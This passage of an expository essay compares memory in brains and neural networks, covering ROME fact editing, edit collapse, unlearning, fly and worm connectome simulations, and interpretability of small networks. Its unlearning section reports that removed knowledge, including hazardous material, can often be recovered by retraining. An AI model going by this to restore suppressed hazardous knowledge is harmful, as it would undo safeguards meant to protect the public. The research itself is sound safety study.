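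(d · k₁)² + (d · k₂)² + … = dᵀCd, where C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …

At the best d, no small adjustment that keeps d · k fixed can reduce the disturbance. This is true only if Cd points along k, so that Cd = λk for some number λ. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives d = λC⁻¹k, and the first requirement then fixes λ:

d = r C⁻¹k / (k · C⁻¹k)

With many outputs, each output has its own r, but the rest of the formula is the same. The change to each weight is therefore one number for its output multiplied by one number for its input. Mathematicians call a table of such products *rank-one*, which gives the method its name.

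The two-weight network W = (3, 1) shows the formula at work. It returns 4 for (1, 1) and 2 for (1, −1), and suppose that the first answer should become 6. For these two keys, C just doubles any list of two numbers, so C⁻¹ halves it:

- C⁻¹k = ½ (1, 1) = (½, ½);
- k · C⁻¹k = ½ + ½ = 1;
- r = 6 − 4 = 2, so d = 2 (½, ½) = (1, 1).

The new weights are (4, 2), which return 6 for (1, 1) and still return 2 for (1, −1).

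C matters more when keys overlap. Suppose the network's other stored key is (1, 0), for which it returns 3. Adding (1, 1) to the weights would raise that answer to 4. The formula instead gives d = (0, 2), which changes the weights to (3, 3). They return 6 for (1, 1) and still return 3 for (1, 0).

Nobody has a list of all the keys stored in a real model, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that GPT-2 XL produced while processing Wikipedia text. Each key has only 6,400 numbers, so an edit generally cannot leave all the keys undisturbed and can only keep the total disturbance small.

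### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

On their project website, Meng and colleagues describe how GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, behaved after such an edit. When asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower from Berlin, the model gave directions to Rome, and when asked what was near the tower, it suggested places in Rome.

For a larger test, the researchers compiled thousands of false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They edited each into a fresh copy of the model and checked whether the new answer had become more probable than the old one, whether this held for other wordings, and whether similar subjects kept their true answers. They compared ROME with simply training one MLP layer further on the new statement.

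| Model and method | New answer preferred | Also in other wordings | Similar subjects keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, further training | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, further training | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

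Further training taught the model the new statement but made many of its answers about similar subjects wrong. ROME mostly avoided this, which is good evidence that the formula describes how an MLP layer can hold a fact. But these scores only compare two answers, so a model can pass without producing the new answer in the text it generates.

### Why a good place to edit need not be where the fact was

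On average, Meng and colleagues' edits carried over best to other wordings at the place where tracing had located the facts, in the middle layers at the last token of the name. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J got right and edited each one at nine layers. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best at the layer where tracing locates that fact.

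The results did not fit this prediction. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relation. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits to layers 4–9 could change facts.

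One weakness is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation in scores, and tracing still explained at most a further 3.2%.

An edit can change a transformer's answer without changing the weights that store the original fact, because the transformer's layers add their outputs together. For example, suppose two small linear networks receive the same input and their answers are added. The first has weights (3, 1) and the second has weights (0, 0), so together they return 4 for (1, 1) and 2 for (1, −1). Adding (1, 1) to the second network's weights makes it contribute 2 for (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1), so the totals become 6 and 2. The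 edit changes only the intended answer, but the original fact is still stored in the first network.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a different kind of behaviour. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up its attention layers) as where it represents truthfulness. Simple edits to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to randomly chosen heads often did nothing noticeable, which seemed to be strong evidence that the 16 heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, random heads worked as well as the chosen ones. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own.

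This shows that a powerful enough search can find a way to produce a behaviour from many places, though it doesn't prove that facts behave likewise, because truthfulness is much broader than the location of a tower. ROME also uses such a search to find a value that makes the model output "Rome". A successful edit therefore shows that the edited weights can control the answer. To find out whether they held the original fact, researchers would have to remove what those weights contribute and see whether that fact disappears while others remain. Even if it did, the weights might only relay the fact, just as the neurons that Han and Josselyn killed might only have relayed a fear.

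### What an edit does not change

A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would change many other beliefs too. *But is it really in Rome?*, an informal series of tests mostly on GPT-2, found that ROME's edits often take effect only when the prompt names the edited subject. With the tower edited to be in Rome, a model asked about the city's sights writes about the Colosseum, and it still mentions the tower in text about Paris. After an edit to the stored fact about the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the model gave the new answer when the prompt named her but the old one when it described her by a film she had appeared in.

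Other edits spread too far. A change to where "cheese" comes from also affected some cheeses, such as cheddar, but not the French word "fromage". After an edit that made one model place the Louvre in Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

ROME may not be the cause of the failure in the reverse direction. Meng and colleagues say that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact stated with Seattle first, so changing both takes two edits. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that started from B. Ordinary training therefore also seems to store facts in only one direction. It is also unclear what a complete edit should change. For example, putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome could imply either that Gustave Eiffel's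 company worked in Italy or that someone moved the tower.

Two-step questions give a clearer test. To name the country the tower is now in, a model must connect the tower to Rome and Rome to Italy. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of one-step questions correctly but only 12.5% of questions with more steps. A newer method, which also changes the parts of the network that pass facts along, reduced the gap from 49 percentage points to about 25.

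*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) offers an explanation, based on the order of the layers, for why edited models can fail two-step questions. If an edit makes layer 18 supply "Rome", but the model finds the country of a city in layer 10, "Rome" appears too late for layer 10 to use it. Writing the same fact into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 points, nearly doubling it, but made the edits less specific and the model's text less natural. So even if an edit at almost any layer can change a direct answer, its position affects how the rest of the network can use the new fact.

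Another approach is to edit the consequences as well. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adjusts the related facts in a chain of reasoning together and reports a 9.4% relative improvement over the best earlier method on questions with two to four steps. But someone has to supply the related facts, whereas a person who learned that the tower had moved would work out many of them herself.

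### Damage from many edits

Each ROME edit disturbs other keys a little, and the disturbances add up. *But is it really in Rome?* reports that the model's performance declines after about ten edits. Meng's group then developed MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Inserting them one after another is harder. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, on an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. With both methods, the model lost the new facts and much of its general language ability after about 2,000 successive edits. When the researchers calculated all the edits together, the model still worked after 10,000.

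An editing method that accounts for only the original keys can damage facts from earlier edits, and its errors can accumulate with each edit. Liu and colleagues prove that a program can add facts one at a time and get exactly the same weights as calculating all the edits together, if it keeps a running total of the earlier keys and corrects the weights accordingly. In practice, rounding errors can still build up.

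Standard tests of editing can completely miss the damage it does to a model. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) reports 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and editing method. Three of the edited models then scored between 21% and 28% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing would score about 25%. Yet these three still gave the new answers every time, and their answers about similar subjects looked normal.

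*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) links such collapses to damage in a few dominant directions of the weight table, which many abilities seem to share. Some of the measured damage came after the abilities had begun to fail, so it may be a result of the collapse as well as a cause. Limiting the growth of the changes helps preserve these abilities. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes a method that kept most language abilities stable through 20,877 edits, while earlier methods lost nearly all of them within about 4,000.

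In models that write computer code, the results of editing depend heavily on where the edits are stored. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), most editing methods' success rates fell close to zero after successive edits about changed programming commands, and one model could only repeat "def", a word that begins a function in Python. GRACE, a method that keeps its edits in a separate store and leaves the original weights unchanged, did far better on unrelated tasks, succeeding on 81–95% of them. This fits the idea that the weights that store a fact also store much else.

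### Deleting a fact or hiding it

Developers also train models to lose some knowledge, such as private data or instructions for making weapons, which is called *unlearning*. As with Ryan's amnesic mice, the question is whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped expressing it.

In the pair of small networks, erasing a fact and suppressing it can give the same outputs. Subtracting (2, 2) from the first network's weights erases the fact that 4 goes with (1, 1). Leaving those weights alone and setting the second network's weights to (−2, −2) suppresses the fact by cancelling the first network's answer. Both changes give 0 for (1, 1) and leave the other answer at 2. But after the second change, resetting the second network's weights to (0, 0) restores the 4 without retraining.

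In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained a version of Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, and it seemed unfamiliar with them in ordinary use. But the next year, Aengus Lynch and colleagues reported that the retrained model did about as well as the original on question-and-answer tests about the books.

Relearning is a stronger test. In 1885, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed that he could relearn forgotten lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them, which suggested that some trace remained. With a model, quick relearning could mean only that the fact is easy to learn, since retraining supplies the answer again. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining models on only some of the unlearned facts. They then tested the models on the other facts,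 which could not be inferred from the first set, and found that the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the methods they tested mostly hid the knowledge. A single block on access to all the facts would explain the result, since weakening it for some facts would make the rest accessible too. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed texts about biological threats from the training data before training. The resulting models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models that had learned the material and then unlearned it.

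### How much a weight can hold

*Specification Oracles* (Cull and McCarthy, 2026) puts recent estimates of storage capacity at a few bits per weight. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and found a limit of about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared about a thousand times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared a hundred times. John Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6 bits per weight using random strings, which have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Computers often use 16 bits for each weight, so most of those bits seem to hold no facts. For comparison, the 26 distinguishable synapse sizes that Bartol's group estimated would allow about 4.7 bits per synapse, though nobody has shown that brains use all 26.

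If Llama 3.1 70B can also store 3.6 bits per weight, its total capacity is about 250 billion bits. The first Harry Potter book has fewer than half a million characters, and good compression needs roughly one bit per character, so the book would take up about 1/500,000 of that capacity.

A model's ability to answer questions also depends on how its facts are related. Cull and McCarthy gave language models 596 facts about invented worlds of rooms, keys and factions. In some worlds every fact was random, and in others a few rules fixed many of the facts. For example, all the rooms in a region might share a hazard. The models stored the facts either in a small set of added weights or in a written note they could consult. Averaged over different storage sizes, the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy with added weights was 18.5 points higher in the orderly worlds than in the random ones. With notes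 the difference was only 1.1 points, because the notes mostly listed facts one by one, much like Evans's list speaker.

The notes were still far more compact. The largest note was limited to 16 kilobytes, while the smallest set of added weights took up about 175. Cull and McCarthy also point out that the weights were trained gradually while the notes were learned by rewriting text, so the weights' advantage in orderly worlds may come from the training rather than from storing facts in weights.

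## Predicting behaviour from the wiring diagrams of nervous systems

For a few small animals, biologists now have a *connectome*, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It is similar to the file of weights that researchers edit in a language model. If structure determines behaviour, someone with the whole map should be able to predict what the animal will do. So far, such predictions have worked surprisingly well for some reflexes in flies and rather badly for worms, and none of the successes involves anything an individual animal learned.

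### The worm whose map came first

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long, and its usual form has exactly 302 neurons. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its wiring diagram, traced from electron microscope images of very thin slices of the worm. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, biologists can identify the same neurons in every worm, and the connections are largely the same from one animal to the next. The 1986 map had a gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, but even after the gap was filled, no one could work out from the map how a worm would behave.

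One reason is that such a map, as Olah noted, may not show whether a neuron excites or inhibits the next. For example, the neuron AFD excites the neuron AIY because it releases a peptide, a small protein-like molecule, even though it also has the machinery to inhibit AIY with the chemical glutamate.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured these effects directly. Every 30 seconds, they used light to activate one neuron in a worm's head and recorded the other neurons' calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

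The researchers then simulated the same experiment from the connectome, letting signals travel along every path. Pairs with stronger predicted responses tended to have stronger measured responses, but the simulation scored below 0 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is the score for predicting the same average response for every pair. Adjusting the strengths and signs of the mapped connections to match the measurements improved the fit, but it was still poor.

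Signals that bypass synapses explain part of the mismatch. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. RID releases peptides that can drift to other cells, and these three types have matching receptors. In mutant worms that cannot release peptides normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. The connectome also predicted the mutants' signals somewhat better than those of other worms, as expected if peptides carry signals that the map leaves out.

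Some of the mismatch may come from the simulation, since wrong assumptions about timing would also make its predictions less accurate. But many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse passed no detectable signal, and that finding does not depend on the simulation. A more serious limitation is that the worms were immobilised and came from an engineered strain that crawls at no more than a fifth of the normal speed, so a healthy worm's signals may differ. Responses in the same pair also varied from one trial to the next, probably in part because of changes in the worm's state, which a map of synapses does not record.

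### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had more success with the fruit fly. They turned its connectome, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. A neuron's voltage v rests at −52 millivolts, and the neuron sends out a pulse, or spike, when v reaches −45. Between spikes,

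dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

where time is in milliseconds and g is the input from other neurons. The term v + 52 pulls the voltage back towards rest. When a connected neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, upwards if the sender is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. It then fades faster than the voltage can follow. One spike through ten synapses therefore raises the voltage by less than half a millivolt, and a neuron usually fires only if many spikes arrive close together.

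The researchers could adjust only one number, the 0.275, and they did not train the simulation to behave like a fly. The other numbers came from the connectome, earlier measurements and software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases.

When the sugar-sensing neurons fired in the simulation, MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis), also fired. This happened in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs after the researchers shuffled the strengths at random. They then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the simulation and, using light, in living flies. The simulation predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did so in the flies. Four other types also extended it, which the simulation had not predicted.

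It was therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been correct for 92. Its 11 predictions of an effect are better evidence, since 10 were correct, while 11 types chosen at random would include only one or two that had an effect.

In the simulation, taste neurons labelled Ir94e inhibited proboscis extension unless the sugar was strong, and they had the same effect in living flies. These results corrected an earlier suggestion that the neurons attract flies to weakly salty food.

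Grooming was an independent test because it uses a different circuit. A fly cleans its antennae when they are moved. In the simulation, one group of neurons in the antenna barely activated a grooming neuron called aBN1 despite having 78 direct synapses onto it, while another group, with 103, activated it strongly. Recordings from flies confirmed both predictions. The simulation suggests that three inhibitory neurons cancel the first group's effect, which counting the direct synapses would not have revealed.

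Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91% were correct, or 84% if the 106 types are excluded. Most of the failures have recognisable causes. Neurons in the simulation are silent until something excites them, so activating an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect on other neurons. In real flies, activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom extends the proboscis, perhaps because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. The simulation's prediction was also wrong for Usnea, a neuron that seems to act through peptides, as RID does in the worm. The simulation also doesn't represent hunger, so its predictions are the same for a hungry fly and a full one.

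The contrast with the worm arises partly because the researchers asked different questions. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied circuits, and they did not expect the simulated firing rates to be accurate. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across most of the worm's head, which is a much harder test.

### Filling in the missing numbers with a task

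A connectome also leaves out how quickly each neuron responds and how strongly each kind of synapse acts. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) estimates these values from a circuit's function. The researchers modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They treated all neurons of a type alike, which reduced the number of unknown values to 734, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

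Without using any recordings from flies, they adjusted the 734 numbers the way one trains an artificial network, until a small decoder could estimate motion in film clips from the neurons' activity. They trained 50 such networks and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to brightening and others to darkening, and the networks' typical prediction was right for all 32 types whose preference was known from experiments. The networks also correctly identified T4 and T5 as groups of neurons that respond to movement in particular directions.

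The wiring and the task both contributed to the predictions. Networks with the full wiring and random values for the 734 numbers predicted the preference for light or dark well but direction badly. Networks trained on the task with only a coarse map of which types connect to which also did badly.

### Simulated flies with bodies

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body that walks, feeds and grooms itself. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, a cofounder called it the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce several behaviours. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model is based on one by Shiu, who now works at Eon, and that the company had not released the link between brain and body,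 which was the new part.

That link matters because the original map covers only the brain. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explains that Eon could not trace the body's real motor neurons, so it connected brain signals to movement patterns in the body model instead. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), a few output neurons set turning, forward speed and proboscis extension. The connectome may therefore influence when the simulated fly turns or eats, but it does not explain how the legs coordinate a step.

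The reported accuracy figures do not measure this simulated fly's behaviour. Cuarto Poder's 91% for reproducing behaviour matches the share of Shiu and colleagues' 164 predictions that held, and Futurism's 95% matches the 101 correct predictions out of 106. Shiu and colleagues' paper includes no simulated body.

Even realistic movement would be weak evidence that a connectome predicts behaviour. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. The researchers call the result "biologically meaningless", because the trained network made up for whatever the connectome lacked.

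Later in 2026, researchers released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) gives its size as about 166,700 neurons. Programmers soon posted videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose source he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer who made the Beat Saber demonstration said that it worked on a single track and made little use of what the fly "saw". A simple check for all such projects would be to shuffle the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, because if the fly then walks or plays equally well, the real wiring contributed nothing.

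### Many circuits, one rhythm

A small circuit in the lobster shows how loosely behaviour and structure can be related. Its neurons fire in a repeating three-part rhythm that drives stomach muscles. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled a simplified version with three neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have five or six strengths, and each neuron came in five or six versions, giving 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 combinations. The researchers simulated every combination and compared the results with 15 features of the rhythm in 99 real lobsters.

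About 2% of the circuits (452,516) matched on every feature. They included every possible combination of the neurons, and six of the seven synapses varied across the whole range of strengths, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving neuron. The seventh nearly always had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. Circuits with identical synapses could also produce quite different rhythms if their neurons had different properties.

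We therefore cannot infer the circuit from its rhythm, though we can still predict the rhythm of a circuit whose settings are all known. Predicting it from a connectome is harder, because a connectome maps the synapses without recording the neurons' own properties, and circuits with identical synapses can produce different rhythms. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that this circuit tolerates changes in its synapses better than changes in its neurons, so the connectome omits the properties that affect the rhythm more.

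In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether such a database of models can show how real circuits are built. Their doubt is reasonable because the simulations show only that lobsters could differ this much, and confirming that they do would require measurements in many lobsters.

Knowing both a circuit's wiring and its task may not be enough to determine the activity inside it. Suppose neuron A connects to B through 2 synapses, and B connects to C through 3. B and C each multiply their input by an unknown number, b and c. If A's activity is 1, then B's is 2b and C's is 3c × 2b = 6bc. If the task requires C's activity to be 12, then bc = 2. B's activity could then be 2 (if b = 1 and c = 2) or 4 (if b = 2 and c = 1). Both possibilities fit the wiring and the task, but a single recording of B would distinguish them.

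The same thing happened among Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 networks. T4c neurons, one kind of T4, respond to upward movement in real flies. Some of the networks reproduced this (average task error 5.297), others had T4c neurons that preferred downward movement (5.316), and others had T4c neurons with no preference (5.357). Task error therefore hardly distinguished networks with the correct preference from those with the opposite one. But keeping only the networks whose T4c neurons preferred upward movement also gave the right answer for two other types of neuron, Mi4 and Mi9.

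Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many neurons must be recorded to predict the activity of the rest when the wiring is known. They used a simulated network, the "teacher", in place of a brain. A second network, the "student", had the same connections but lacked the teacher's settings for single neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then compared the activity of the remaining neurons in the two networks. With only a few recorded neurons, the student predicted the others well above chance, whereas a student without the teacher's wiring failed to predict them. Their tests included networks based on the connectomes of the fly larva's movement circuit and the adult fly's compass.

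The number of recordings needed depended on the number of independent patterns in the activity, not the number of neurons. If a thousand neurons all follow mixtures of three patterns, a few recordings may be enough. This is encouraging for large brains doing simple things, but less so for memory, because an animal that has learned many things can probably produce many more patterns than a short recording would show.

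### What one animal has learned

Shiu and colleagues built their simulation from one fly's connectome and tested its predictions on other flies. This could work only because flies share the circuits for feeding and grooming, which develop largely without training. Lappalainen and colleagues gave all neurons of a type the same settings, which removes most of what an individual fly might have learned. Learning did not produce these circuits, so they are not stored structure. They are good evidence that wiring can govern behaviour, but not that anyone can find a memory in the wiring.

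To do that, a researcher would have to separate the effects of learning from the wiring plan shared by the species and from chance differences between individuals. The researcher would also need to know what the neurons do, since the strength of a synapse does not by itself show what it represents. The synapses that link landmarks to headings in the fly's compass may be a good place to start, because researchers already know a lot about the neurons on both sides of them.

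The *Memory Decoding Challenge* is to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections. Aspirational Neuroscience and the Carboncopies Foundation run a journal club about it, which in May 2025 discussed the electron microscopy of engram cells by Uytiepo and colleagues. That study does not meet the challenge, because its images showed how the labelled cells' connections differed but not what the mouse had learned to fear. The organisers still presented the challenge as open at that time, and none of the worm and fly simulations attempts it, so probably nobody has met it.

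A convincing attempt to read a memory from a brain map would keep the training secret from the people reading the map. Suppose that experimenters taught each of ten mice to fear one of two chambers, then gave the readers only maps of the mice's brains. Someone guessing would name the right chamber for all ten mice only about once in a thousand attempts. Maps from other trained mice might not help much, because each mouse may use different cells for the same chamber, so the readers would have to trace the connections back to the senses. Success would be the most direct evidence yet that synapses store the content of a memory. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the information might lie in molecules that the map leaves out, or be in the map in a form that nobody yet knows how to read.

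## Reading behaviour from the weights of artificial networks

A connectome leaves out much of what determines an animal's behaviour, such as the properties of its individual neurons. By contrast, Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that an artificial network's weights and architecture (the plan of its layers and connections) together determine what it does with every possible input. Running the network therefore shows how it responds to a particular input. Reading the weights is worthwhile only if it produces a description that is short enough to understand and also covers inputs nobody has tried. Researchers have produced such descriptions for a few small networks, and in late 2026 several groups began assigning the task to language models.

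### Addition on a dial

*Mechanistic interpretability* research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. One of its most complete results comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer. They trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 *modulo 113*, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more. For example, 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training.

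The network works roughly as if it had several dials, each with 113 marks and one hand. On a dial with frequency k, the number a moves the hand ka marks from the top, going around as often as necessary. The tip of the hand then has two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. As a goes from 0 to 112, each coordinate rises and falls k times, so the network represents numbers as waves.

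To add b, the hand has to move another kb marks. School trigonometry gives the new position in terms of the old ones:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then needs a score for every possible answer c. It uses

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, the last layer can store them as weights and compute the score as a weighted sum.

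This score is highest at the right answer. If c equals a + b, or differs from it by exactly 113, the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. For any other c, the difference a + b − c is not a multiple of 113. Neither is k times that difference, because 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, so the cosine is less than 1. Because it may be only slightly less, the network adds up the cosines for several frequencies. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at others.

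In the network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied most closely, the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, some of the scores for 60 + 70 are:

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
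| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

On the first dial alone, the answer 9 scores 0.998 and almost ties with 17. With all five dials, no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

The researchers found the waves by breaking the network's table of embeddings down into frequencies, nearly all of which were absent. They then tested the explanation by *ablation*, removing part of a system to see what it contributes. Removing one of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except those five made it perform slightly better.

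Someone who measured the waves in the weights could also have seen that a general method was forming before any test of the network's answers showed it. Early in training, the network got the training pairs right and nearly all other pairs wrong, much like Evans's list speaker. Thousands of training steps later, it suddenly began to get new pairs right. But the waves had been growing gradually while its answers to new pairs were still poor.

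The researchers succeeded in large part because modular addition has a compact mathematical solution, which they knew enough mathematics to recognise. They also ran the network many times to check their reading.

### The same answers from different algorithms

Two networks can both use waves but combine them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained networks with slightly different designs on the same kind of sum. Some moved the hand around the dial as described above, while others used the midpoint between the tips of the two hands. Zhong and colleagues call the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza. Both kinds of network reached almost perfect accuracy.

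An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. The midpoint between 2 and 6 lies in the direction of 4, which is half of 8, so the network can read the sum from the direction. The midpoint between 3 and 5 also lies towards 4, but because 3 and 5 are closer together, it is further from the centre, at 0.87 of the hand's length instead of 0.5 for 2 and 6. A network that uses midpoints will therefore give 8 a higher score for 3 + 5 than for 2 + 6. If the numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre of the dial and has no direction. The network then has to rely on its other frequencies, where the same two numbers have different positions on the dial.

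As with the lobster's stomach rhythm, different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A Clock and a Pizza give the same final answers, but we can distinguish them by the scores behind those answers, because only a Pizza's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are. An explanation that holds for one network may therefore fail for another that has learned the same task equally well.

Other differences between networks' weights do not affect behaviour, as *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. For example, swapping two units in a layer has no effect if their outgoing connections are swapped too. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ equivalent orders. Comparing two such networks weight by weight would therefore show large differences even though they behave identically.

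In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether a single network has a single explanation, using networks so small that they could list every candidate. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, that one part could fit several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the usual intervention tests.

A network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on shows how this can happen. Let p and q be 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and let

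h₁ = p + q, h₂ = max(0, p + q − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

The output is 1 if exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. We could read h₁ as counting the switches that are on and h₂ as cancelling the count when it reaches two. We could also read h₁ as "at least one", h₂ as "both", and the output as "at least one but not both". Copying activations between runs does not tell us which reading is right. If we copy h₁ = 2 from the run with both switches on into a run with only one on, the output becomes 2. Both readings predict a yes here, and 2 is a yes if anything above ½ counts as one.

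These two readings hardly conflict, since the first only describes h₁ in more detail. Either can be used to predict the network's answers, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it supports prediction and control. The Clock and the Pizza are more troubling because they imply different scores for the network, so anyone who assumed the wrong one would misjudge when the network is close to an error.

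### Giving the weights to a language model

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading language model, the weights of other networks as rows of numbers. They asked it in plain English what a network did, how to repair it, or what weights a new network should have. In a post published on 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they call this *weight-space programming* because the language model reads and writes the weights directly, without the usual gradual training of the target network.

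*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises their results. Without any tools, Astra named the game that each of four small networks played. It also repaired a network whose simulated car kept stalling on a ramp. It changed 3.5% of the weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 trials. But in four attempts it could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too ready to agree with users). Most of the tests had one to four attempts, and the post gave no grading rules or controls.

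A group at the Alan Turing Institute in London began repeating the work the next day. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, three for each of the four networks. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each table of weights, both models did no better than chance, so the answers depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on the network's size or the wording of the question.

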